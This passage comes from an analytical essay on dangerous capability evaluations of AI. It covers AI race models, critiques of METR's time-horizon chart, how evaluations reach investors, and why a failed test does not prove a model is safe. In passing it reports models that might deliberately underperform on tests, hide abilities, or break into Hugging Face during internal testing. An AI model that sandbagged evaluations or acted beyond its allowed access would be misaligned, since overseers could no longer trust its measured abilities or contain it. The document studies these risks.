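In the second example, uninformed teams choose a safety level of one half. With private knowledge, the winner's average capability is 1/3 and its safety is 1/3 divided by 1.5, or 2/9, so the risk is 7/9. With public knowledge, the average gap is 1/6, the leader's average safety is 1/3, and the risk is 2/3. Publication is safer than private knowledge here because it stops a fairly strong team from gambling out of fear of an opponent who is well behind. Under these formulas, the same is true for any two teams whenever *μ* is no larger than *e* and *e* is below 1.

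Secrecy does better when *μ* is large. Under private knowledge, the winner is then reckless only if every team is weak, which is rare, whereas under public knowledge it is enough for the top two teams to be close.

The three cases roughly correspond to no evaluation, a private evaluation and a published one. In the first example, the risk rises from zero to a third as soon as teams learn their own capabilities, but this is weak evidence against testing because the theory leaves out what developers learn about danger. Its teams already know exactly how much danger each safety level leaves, whereas real developers run dangerous capability evaluations because they don't know what their models could do or which precautions would be enough. The theory is more useful for comparing private results with published ones, where the answer depends on *e* and *μ*.

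### When a small lead does not settle the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, so they gave the weaker side a chance. In their version two states compete, and if *k* is a side's capability minus its safety, side *i* beats side *j* with probability

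$$P(i\text{ wins})=\frac{\exp(mk_i)}{\exp(mk_i)+\exp(mk_j)}$$

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a lead improves the chance of winning. At *m* = 0, each side has a 50% chance regardless of who leads. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning at *m* = 6 and a 99% chance at *m* = 50.

This matters most for rivals who know they are evenly matched. In the 2013 model they abandon safety completely, because *Δ* is zero. With luck included, cutting corners is less tempting because it only slightly improves a team's chance of winning, and the equilibrium safety level is 2/(*me*) or 1, whichever is lower. At full enmity, both sides take every precaution up to *m* = 2, half of them at *m* = 4, and a tenth at *m* = 20.

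Publishing capabilities therefore reduces competition between sides that turn out to be far apart and intensifies it between sides that turn out to be close. As decisiveness falls, close rivals quickly become more careful, while under private information a weak side that can't see its opponent's capabilities changes its behavior slowly. With *μ* = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was riskier than private information above *m* = 6 and safer below it.

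That threshold is demanding, because at *m* = 6 a side that dropped every precaution would beat an equally capable and completely careful rival 99.8% of the time. At these values, publication is the more dangerous choice only if recklessness nearly guarantees victory.

The two papers agree on the mathematics, since the later model turns into the earlier one as *m* grows without limit. They differ on how surely a lead brings victory, and the 2013 paper assumes that the leader is certain to win. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that leading AI laboratories regularly published their capabilities and still invested in safety, contrary to the 2013 paper's prediction. This is weak evidence, since nobody knows how much the laboratories would have invested under secrecy. The three also warn against relying heavily on any one model, including their own.

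They illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. The American program was close behind and could see the Soviet success, and the United States sped up and launched its own satellite within four months. With long-range missiles, the problem was secrecy. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had only four missiles, when they themselves already had 40. Four years later the United States had more than 1,000.

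These cases are hand-picked, and their outcomes had many other causes. But the danger in the missile case is real for AI too, because companies also boast and rivals have to guess how much is true. An independent evaluation can show that a competitor is weaker than its announcements suggest.

It is hard to say whether AI is a decisive race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field and high when a technology refines an existing one. In 1939–1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk and the race had become much more decisive. AI has probably moved in the same direction, because developers can predict fairly well how much more computing power will improve their models. If AI systems take over much of AI research, a small lead could also grow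 by itself. The case for publishing capabilities would then be weaker than it was in 2023, although a lead in products is still far from permanent.

### How well AI companies fit these models

Neither theory accounts for how much rivals learn in other ways. Once a model is on sale, any competitor can buy access and test it. Staff change employers, and *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* lists theft and leaks among the ways that AI advances spread. Rivals therefore know much more than the private case assumes, even when a developer withholds an evaluation. Publishing it changes fairly little after launch, but more while the model is still internal.

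Evaluations are also imprecise, whereas the teams in the public case know each other's capabilities exactly. A score as uncertain as METR's time horizon can reveal a large gap but can't show whether a competitor is 5% ahead. Reporting only that a model had passed a threshold would be even less precise.

Both theories also assume that the race ends when one side wins, and in their basic versions only the winner can cause a disaster. AI companies, however, release one model after another, and a company in third place can also cause an accident. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, overall risk rose regardless of what the sides knew, because each side bore less of the harm from its own carelessness.

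Information can be valuable when companies interact repeatedly, since each can slow down on condition that its rivals do the same. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each change their speed at any time, within a range from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research. The firms can avoid all risk by both advancing at speed *g*, but each is tempted to race in secret.

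If models stay hidden for a time *L* before deployment, a firm that cheats builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can notice. With *g* at one half and *L* at six months, the lead is three months of full-speed work. When the danger is moderate, restraint holds only if this lag is short enough. The lag makes no difference when the danger is so low that the firms race anyway or so high that they hold back anyway. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the lag. In this setting, news of a rival's capabilities supports caution, the opposite of its effect in the first example from 2013.

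Faster news does not always help, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, models firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. But if each is only moderately confident that its rival is rational, faster news can tempt both to wait for the other to stop first. Early stopping may then be impossible to sustain until detection gets faster still. In both papers, firms need prompt, reliable news about whether a rival has slowed down, and a cyber score published on launch day gives them little of it.

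*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some idea of how people react to a rival's progress. In the experiment, paired participants repeatedly chose between a safe move worth one step and an unsafe move worth one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately but increased a player's chance of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

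In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the most reliable predictor of unsafe play was the opponent's last move. People were more likely to play unsafe after seeing an opponent do so. They also tended to play unsafe when they were behind, but this result barely reached statistical significance in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and missed it in another (p = 0.113). If the effect is real, it counts against the idea that people who learn they are behind will take fewer risks. The experiment varied only the size of the risk, so it can't show whether hiding the opponent's progress would have made anyone safer. But players also became more careful after their opponent played safe, which suggests that developers should publish their precautions along with their capabilities.

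Governments read the same results, but neither race theory includes a regulator. In the first example from 2013, if a government responded to a published evaluation by banning any safety level below 0.5, the second team could no longer overtake by dropping all its precautions. The leader could then stay ahead with a safety level of 0.5 plus the gap between the teams. The disaster risk would fall from 42% to about 11%, well below the 33% for teams that kept their results private and faced no rule. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, and the rule would have to be enforceable. A government might also react as the United States did to Sputnik, by funding its own side to go faster. The government's response to publication could easily matter more than the rivals' response.

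### Head starts for defenders

In cybersecurity, it matters whether attackers or defenders benefit first, as well as how developers react to each other. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model a laboratory that has built a stronger AI system and must decide when attackers and defenders each get access. The paper is about releasing a system rather than publishing an evaluation, but it helps show what could be lost if a rival reacts early.

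An attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw and then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. Landolt and colleagues estimated each side's chance of completing a step in a given week with several AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Their estimates imply that if both sides have Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about seven weeks on average to have a working exploit and a defender needs about ten to ship a patch. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, its average rises to nearly twelve weeks, so the defender is faster on average.

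When attackers and defenders moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview at the same time, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders' losses barely changed. Giving defenders Mythos Preview before attackers got it lowered the frequency to 0.26 and cut defenders' losses by more than a quarter. Withholding the model from everyone gave defenders no such advantage, because both sides stayed on the older one. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start for defenders was 24 weeks.

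The exact length of the head start means little because it depends on a penalty for delay that Landolt and colleagues chose themselves, and on success rates estimated by five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1. The finding that some head start is better than none is more robust, because it held in 80 to 95% of runs in which they varied those rates.

Publishing an evaluation during the defenders' head start doesn't give attackers access to the model, and it may persuade more defenders to use the time. The danger is that the published result could lead a rival developer to release an equally strong model before the head start is over. If that happened in week ten, the planned 24-week head start would end 14 weeks early. Landolt and colleagues consider only one laboratory and leave competition to future work.

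## How results reach investors and customers

Investors and customers read published evaluations, as rival developers do. When AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra could cheaply take over a hardened network, a bank could read the report as a product test, and an investor could read it as evidence that OpenAI had something to sell. A model able to do serious harm can presumably also do valuable work, so a finding that it is dangerous can also help sell it. If such findings bring in money, developers can buy more computing power and build more dangerous models sooner, even if no rival learns anything new.

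Outside testers are especially persuasive because buyers give less weight to what a seller tells them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investor sees a 50% chance that a model can do a skilled engineer's work. If the company would say the model can do this work whether or not it was true, its claim gives the investor no reason to change that estimate. But if an outside tester would report the ability 90% of the time when it is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, a positive report raises the estimate to 90%.

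A developer's own warning can also be persuasive, because companies don't normally volunteer that their products are dangerous. This reasoning holds only while the admission hurts the company. Once warnings attract customers, a company has a reason to issue them whether or not they are true, so they deserve no more trust than its other marketing claims.

### How METR's chart became a market indicator

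METR's time horizon has an unusual advantage as a financial indicator because it is measured in hours of skilled human work, which seem easy to multiply by a wage. By contrast, few investors know what to do with a score of 83% on a hacking benchmark.

In April 2026, the New York Times article *How do you measure an AI boom?* reported that Wall Street investors were studying METR's chart for signs that the boom was speeding up or tapering off, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had fought to outdo each other's scores. The reporter thought it "only a slight exaggeration" to say the chart was holding up the global stock market. METR had about 30 employees at the time. Philanthropies provided most of its funding, and AI companies gave it free computing credits but no money, which helps explain why people trusted it.

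This is good evidence that investors paid attention, but weaker evidence that they acted, since no fund manager in the article describes buying or selling because of a time horizon. The account of companies competing over scores conflicts with what the frontier company employee said in the online discussion with Cole Wyeth, and neither side offers documents.

METR has also published results that would discourage an investor. In a 2025 randomized trial, software developers believed that AI tools made them about 20% faster, but the tools made them 19% slower. Skeptics took this as proof that AI coding was mostly hype. METR later estimated that the tools had probably begun to speed developers up by about 20%.

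METR's staff have tried to correct misreadings of the chart. In February 2026, MIT Technology Review called it the most misunderstood graph in AI. Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told the magazine that people were reading too much into it in a number of ways, as the journalist Derek Thompson recounts. The January note that Thomas Kwa wrote for METR contains several corrections that matter to anyone putting a price on AI companies:

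- Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, so a 50% horizon of several hours doesn't mean that a business can hand over tasks of that length.
- Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work automated, because a model that fails less often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.
- On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between how much a job paid and how often a model succeeded at it. Kwa could not explain this.

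The SWE-Lancer result is the most awkward for investors because it undermines multiplying hours by a wage. The corrections do not seem to have reduced interest in the chart. Three months after the note, the New York Times described it as an obsession. Kwa still stands by the long-run trend, which he considers more important than any single model's score.

### Witkin's critique

In *Against the METR graph*, AI researcher Nathan Witkin says he thinks the chart can't be fixed. He starts with how realistic the tasks are. METR had rated them on 16 features that make real work messy, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result.

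The more serious complaint concerns the human times on the vertical axis. Of the 170 tasks behind the original chart, 97 came from HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks. METR based the human times for these tasks on 286 successful attempts, about three per task. It recruited the participants mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so people earned more if they worked slowly. It also paid bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus. On problems from METR's own software, the staff who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired. A task that counts as five hours on the chart might therefore take an expert only one hour.

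Witkin also estimates that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks carried some risk that models had already seen them or their solutions. METR later recalculated models' time horizons without its public tasks, and most changed little. This partly addresses the concern, although METR used a newer set of tasks.

Defenders of the chart usually reply that the trend survives even if the individual times are wrong. If METR's participants took five times too long on every task, every horizon would shrink by the same factor and the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin answers that the error is probably larger for long tasks, where expertise saves more time. To see how much this could matter, suppose that an expert's time is related to METR's recorded time *t* by

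$$t_{\text{expert}} = a\,t^{\gamma}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad D_{\text{expert}} = \frac{D}{\gamma}$$

where *D* is the doubling time and *γ* is below 1 if experts' advantage grows with task length. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. If experts were no faster on the shortest tasks and ten times faster on the longest, the range would shrink to a factor of 1,000, which makes *γ* three quarters. A doubling time of seven months would become a little over nine. Progress would be slower than METR reported, but it would still be exponential.

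The critique applies more strongly to the scores of individual models and to claims of recent acceleration. METR's error bars account for the choice of tasks but not for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. Kwa also concedes that most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, so METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, which is the kind of change investors were watching for.

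These flaws don't make the chart a less effective advertisement, because a wrong number can excite investors just as much as a correct one. If Witkin is right, the chart may have attracted money while giving governments less information than they thought.

### Warnings as publicity

A warning can attract a lot of attention. In February 2019, long before METR's chart, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news, and declined to release the full version for fear of misuse. The announcement made OpenAI widely known, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Some researchers thought withholding the model was wise, and others called it a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages from May and the full model in November, after the harms it feared had not appeared, probably in part because people could already get similar models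 elsewhere.

OpenAI gave up little revenue by withholding GPT-2, since it was not yet selling access to its models. But we can't judge a company's sincerity from publicity alone, because a sincere warning also attracts attention. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Fortune (2026) suggested that doing so could benefit the company in the long run, as it was reportedly preparing to sell shares.

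Critics can also add to the publicity. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claims about its product's power but calls that power bad. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea with the writer Cory Doctorow's joke that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling investors a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns that Meta's advertising controls minds repeats the company's pitch to investors. Vice applied Vinsel's argument to predictions of AI doom, noting that people make such predictions when they are selling something.

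Vinsel's argument applies better to some uses of evaluations than to evaluations themselves. A good evaluator checks the company's claim instead of assuming it, and sometimes finds less than the company would like, as METR did in its trial of coding tools. The argument applies more when a journalist or campaigner repeats a striking score without its conditions, for example by reporting a 50% time horizon as hours of unsupervised work. Because Vinsel's complaint is about exaggeration, it doesn't cover dangerous abilities that are real, which will also attract investors and give them better reason to invest.

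### What Anthropic told investors

Securities filings help test the idea that danger attracts investors and customers, because a prospectus is meant to sell shares, but a company that hides a serious risk in it can be sued. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, 2026. The cover pages describe the company's commitment to AI safety and its legal duty to balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

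The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in the filing, plays down the danger "quite a lot", and tries to sound like a normal company. In Fortune, Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company had little to say about the risks to people other than investors. If Anthropic believed that frightening claims would sell its shares, it had a good opportunity to emphasize them in the filing and did not. But lawyers vet every line of a prospectus, so that is also where one would least expect a company to show off.

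Anthropic did make a claim about dangerous progress to investors in the amendments that followed. Its safety framework has a threshold for research progress, which the company meets if AI assistance doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found that the first amendment, filed on November 2, added a warning to the risk factors that Anthropic "may imminently meet" this threshold.

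Three days later, METR published two documents. In its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR noted that much of the evidence redacted by Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were still quite uncertain about it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

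On November 10, Anthropic filed a second amendment stating that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but the one investors read was largely a forecast and did not come from a test of a current model.

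An investor could take the November 10 statement as good news, even though a reader worried about safety would take it as a warning that research might outrun the company's precautions. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as having AI improve AI, and thinks the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. On that reading, meeting the threshold suggests that the plan is working. A blogger at Rentier Digital wrote of an earlier Anthropic publication that "the warning and the product catalog are the same document." Anthropic need not have intended the statement to appeal to investors, because a lawyer worried about liability would have wanted it in the filing even if it scared buyers away.

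### Whether evaluations moved money

If evaluations do bring in money, the timing of investments, the reasons investors give, or customer surveys could show it. So far, the only evidence is anecdotal.

The timing of a share price move would be the best evidence that an evaluation affected investors if the evaluation came as a surprise on a day with little other news. Anthropic's share sale did not meet those conditions. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports that the company set its price of $83 on November 18, above a planned range of $70 to $78. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares closed just over $97 on their first day, up 17%, even though US stock indexes were at seven-month lows. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after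 record IPO* (2026).

In the weeks before, however, Anthropic had also published its quarterly results, released a new model and promoted the sale to investors in a video. Trading began nine days after the threshold statement, so the first-day rise was probably not a reaction to it.

Prediction markets offered a better test while Anthropic was still private. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's valuation on them fell by about 4% on news of its third-quarter revenue. A jump within hours of METR's reports on November 5 or the amendment on November 10 would be real evidence of an effect, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of prices before and after those events.

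Revenue explains much of the rise in Anthropic's value, apart from any effect of evaluations. The September 2025 valuation below comes from Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the later ones from Inquisitr, and the revenue figures from Rijo. The last column divides each valuation by four times the quarterly revenue.

| Date | Valuation | Quarterly revenue | Valuation per dollar of yearly revenue |
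|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $1.4 billion (third quarter of 2025) | $33 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $11.6 billion (second quarter of 2026) | $21 |
| November 2026 | about $1.5 trillion | $17.0 billion (third quarter of 2026) | $22 |

Investors paid less for each dollar of current revenue in 2026 than in 2025. If findings of dangerous capabilities had made them much more optimistic about future sales, we might expect them to have paid more. This is a crude test, because the price per dollar of revenue usually falls as a company's growth slows, and evaluations might have kept it from falling further.

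Analysts' stated reasons are mostly financial. PitchBook (2026), a provider of investment data, calculated that the May valuation required gross margins of 40 to 50% and yearly revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030. It thought company disclosures could support the margins but not the revenue forecast. A chart of rising capability could influence that forecast, because forecasting sales in 2030 requires guessing how good the models will be.

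Inter Capital, an investment firm and not a neutral source, lists published safety research among Claude's selling points, along with coding ability and Anthropic's legal structure. It presents the research as a reason for regulated industries to trust the product, so it is using the research more to reassure customers than to advertise dangerous capabilities.

Customers seem to have priorities other than dangerous capability evaluations. In a survey of 820 decision-makers cited in Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, 55% named reliability and false answers as their top challenge in adopting generative AI, and 53% pointed to privacy and security. These answers don't show whether an evaluation influenced a purchase. A better survey would show half of the buyers a published result from a cyber evaluation and compare how much each half would spend.

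Customers' own use of the product is a simpler explanation for most of the spending. Rijo reports that Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year and net revenue retention of about 900%. Retention at that level normally means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Those customers had already tried the models on their own work and probably had little need for METR or AISI to tell them what the models could do.

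## How test results are used to justify releasing a model

Until a model is released, customers can't judge it by its work, and governments and the public depend mainly on the developer's account of its tests. Developers often conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability because testers looked for it and did not find it, and then that the model is safe to release because it lacks that ability. Critics who think evaluations legitimize dangerous models mostly object to these two inferences.

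### From "not found" to "safe to release"

A successful test proves that the model can do the task. A failed test proves much less, because a better prompt or tool might have led to success. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore describe a test result as a lower bound on ability. Let *E* be all the ways of drawing an ability out of a model, *T* the ways that evaluators tried, and *S*(*e*) the model's success rate with method *e*. Then

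$$\max_{e\in T}S(e)\;\le\;\max_{e\in E}S(e)$$

because *T* is only part of *E*. Evaluators measure the left side, but safety depends on the right side, and nobody has a principled way to measure the gap. It can be very large. On CyberSecEval 2, a public test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With new supporting software called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

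Repeated attempts matter even if evaluators have found the best method. Suppose a model fails all 30 of its attempts at a task. Its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker who could make 50 independent attempts at that rate, and recognize a success, would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

The claim that the model lacks the ability is therefore too strong. When the concern is criminal misuse, a weaker claim is enough, because evaluators only have to be better than attackers at bringing the ability out. Barnett and Thiergart think this is achievable against amateurs, particularly when evaluators can test a model without safety training or train it further, which attackers can't do through a public website. They doubt that evaluators can match a determined state. Evaluators lose their advantage if someone steals the model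 or the developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

A model that acts on its own is harder to evaluate because it might use its abilities better than any human tester can, or deliberately do badly on the test. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks on GPT-5. An AI review of the model's written reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The checklist is useful but depends on the developer answering truthfully.

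Even if the model lacks the ability today, calling its release safe assumes that the evaluators thought of every serious threat and that nobody will soon find a better elicitation method. If the model has the ability, the case for release depends on safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* recommends testing a model with and without its safeguards, and sets out what each combination of results would justify.

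| Result without safeguards | Response to dangerous requests with safeguards | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses | Release is probably safe, even with downloadable weights |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | Release may be safe, but a stronger model will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability found | Refuses | Release may be safe as a restricted online service, but not with downloadable weights |
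| Dangerous ability found | Often complies | No release until the safeguards are stronger |

The third row assumes that the safeguards are running. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for those chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic then retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Contractors are presumably less dangerous than anonymous customers. But during those eleven months, any claim that the filters covered all use of the models was false, and no capability test would have revealed the gap.

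Testing a model just before release is also too late for some risks. In a January 2025 post, METR argued that this is not an adequate framework because models can be dangerous before public deployment. OpenAI's models were still undergoing an internal test when they broke into Hugging Face. Developers usually deal with this by looking for precursors, weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can guarantee the order. A single improvement in training could produce the precursor and the dangerous ability together.

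### Easy tests and hard tests

In 2024 the researcher Luca Righetti pointed out that the relatively easy tests companies were running were more informative when a model failed than when it passed. A model that can't answer questions about virology probably can't guide a novice through making a virus, but one that answers them well has shown only that it knows the subject. Righetti is concerned with whether the task resembles the harm, while Barnett and Thiergart are concerned with whether the model can do the task.

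Some invented numbers show how these concerns fit together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous before anyone tests it.

| Test | Dangerous models that would pass | Harmless models that would pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Easy, with poor elicitation | 70% | 50% | 26% | 13% |
| Hard | 50% | 2% | 86% | 11% |

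A model's failure on an easy test for a dangerous capability is good evidence of safety only if the evaluators elicited the model's ability well. Passing is very weak evidence of danger, so a company whose model passes can reasonably argue that the test was too easy and commission a harder one.

Righetti worried that if companies keep moving to a slightly harder test, models may eventually pass every existing test while decision-makers still consider the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions. Models had already done about as well as biology PhD students on hard questions that the UK institute commissioned, even though the students had an hour per question and could look things up. In a FutureHouse study, models were still far behind PhD-level researchers at working out why a laboratory protocol had failed, although the researchers could use tools and the models could not.

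This has more or less happened for AI research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated, meaning they no longer distinguished between strong models. Anthropic still rated the risk "low", but with noticeably less confidence.

Righetti wanted companies and experts to agree in advance on a test hard enough to justify action. One possibility was a large randomized trial in which non-experts tried to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each participant would get $50,000, perhaps three months, and access to a secure laboratory set up like a garage lab.

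The laboratory trial with 153 participants is a smaller test of the same kind. It used mid-2025 models, so a developer could not cite it to justify releasing a much stronger model at the end of 2026.

### What company reports explain

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He concluded that most of the reports did not support the companies' claims, mainly because the companies rarely explained why their results indicated safety.

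For example, OpenAI reported four tests of its o3 model's biology knowledge and troubleshooting. It described the first as approaching saturation, and on the other three o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. But it did not explain how it knew that o3 had not yet reached that point, or which result would have changed that conclusion.

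Stein-Perlman also thought companies were not eliciting their models' full abilities. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. But if weaker elicitation caused even part of the gap, Anthropic's results understated what users could get from the newer model.

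A commenter defended the companies' high thresholds by arguing that the tests leave out long-term memory and continuous learning, so a model can score well and still be of little practical use. That may be a good reason not to panic over a high score, but it is a poor basis for claiming safety, because if the commenter is right, the tests don't measure what matters.

Reports from 2026 address part of the criticism. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims and lists limitations, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. Mowshowitz was initially skeptical of such reports, but writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic volunteered a lot of new information, some of it alarming.

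System cards have also improved in at least one area. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.5. Anthropic's threshold is a factor of two, so readers could see both the estimate and the level that would have changed the company's conclusion. Stein-Perlman had found such a level missing in 2025. However, readers could not check the estimate without access to internal evidence.

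In cybersecurity, OpenAI no longer justifies release by arguing that its best model lacks dangerous capabilities. It rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" and released it anyway, relying on safeguards and limits on access. Stein-Perlman's complaint about unexplained reassurance from capability tests doesn't apply to that decision. Outsiders can't tell from a capability test whether the safeguards were good enough.

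### Military use and older safety standards

In 2025, Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected to the whole approach. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that AI companies and safety organizations have replaced established engineering standards with vaguer ones of their own. They call this "safety revisionism". They are most concerned about the armed forces, where a system that fails can kill soldiers or civilians.

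In the older approach, traced to the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers then have to show that a particular system stays within the limit in a particular setting. They set out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for that use.

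According to Khlaaf and West, AI developers have borrowed the term without keeping its original meaning. The developers promise in their frameworks to prevent a "catastrophe" without defining it or saying what probability of one is tolerable, and they choose the capability thresholds themselves. Khlaaf and West compare testing a general-purpose model for military use to certifying a "generic" vehicle, whereas aviation authorities approve a specific design against specific requirements.

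Dangerous capability evaluations also measure the wrong quantity for a military buyer, because they test whether a model can ever do something, while a commander needs to know how often it will fail. Khlaaf and West give the example of Safety Integrity Levels, a scale that engineers use for safety systems. Level 1 allows a system to fail 1 to 10% of the times it is needed, and Level 4 no more than 0.01%. Demonstrating with 95% confidence that a system stays within the 10% limit would take 29 trials without a failure, and the 0.01% limit would take about 30,000. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 completed runs on Zero Energy are alarming evidence of ability, but they are too few to show even Level 1 reliability.

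Khlaaf and West's main example is Task Force Lima, which the US Department of Defense set up to create a framework for evaluating general-purpose AI models. They write that the task force took a "capabilities evaluation" approach instead of starting from the military's usual testing practice, and that it ended with a new office for rapid experimentation. Meanwhile, the Navy's chief information officer did not recommend commercial models for operational use and warned that they had inherent security vulnerabilities.

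This shows that capability testing was part of military planning, but not that it caused the armed forces to accept an unsafe system. Khlaaf and West do not identify a purchase that went ahead because of such a test and would have failed the older procedure. They also blame fear of losing an arms race with China, which could have caused the same hurry without any evaluations. Their description of dangerous capabilities as speculative has become harder to defend, at least for hacking. The argument about reliability has held up better, because a model that can take over a network may still be too erratic to help choose targets.

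### The charge of safetywashing

AI safety researchers were already using the word "safetywashing" before Ren and colleagues applied it to benchmarks that mostly track general ability. The word is modeled on "greenwashing", which is often illustrated with hotels that asked guests to reuse towels to help the environment and saved on laundry. In the wider sense, a company is safetywashing if it misleads people into thinking that its products are safe or that safety is one of its priorities. The public is then less worried than it should be, and the company has less reason to do expensive safety work because it already gets credit for cheaper measures.

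A company can use an accurate test result to justify releasing a model if it leaves out how little the result shows. Meta's report on Llama 3.1 comes close to this. Apart from its cyber tests, Meta publicly described its weapons evaluations in only one sentence, which stated that it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious users could do. Meta did not make clear whether it had tested the model with safeguards. Because Meta published the weights, anyone could remove the safeguards, so a test that included them would have shown almost nothing about what attackers could do.

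A poor report is not enough to support the charge of misleading people, since Meta may have run a good test and described it badly. It would help to know in advance what the company would do if the test found a dangerous capability. Testing puts a release at risk when the company has committed to delaying any model that scores above a certain level, but a company that publishes only reassuring results is using them to advertise its model.

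### When the developer chooses the tester

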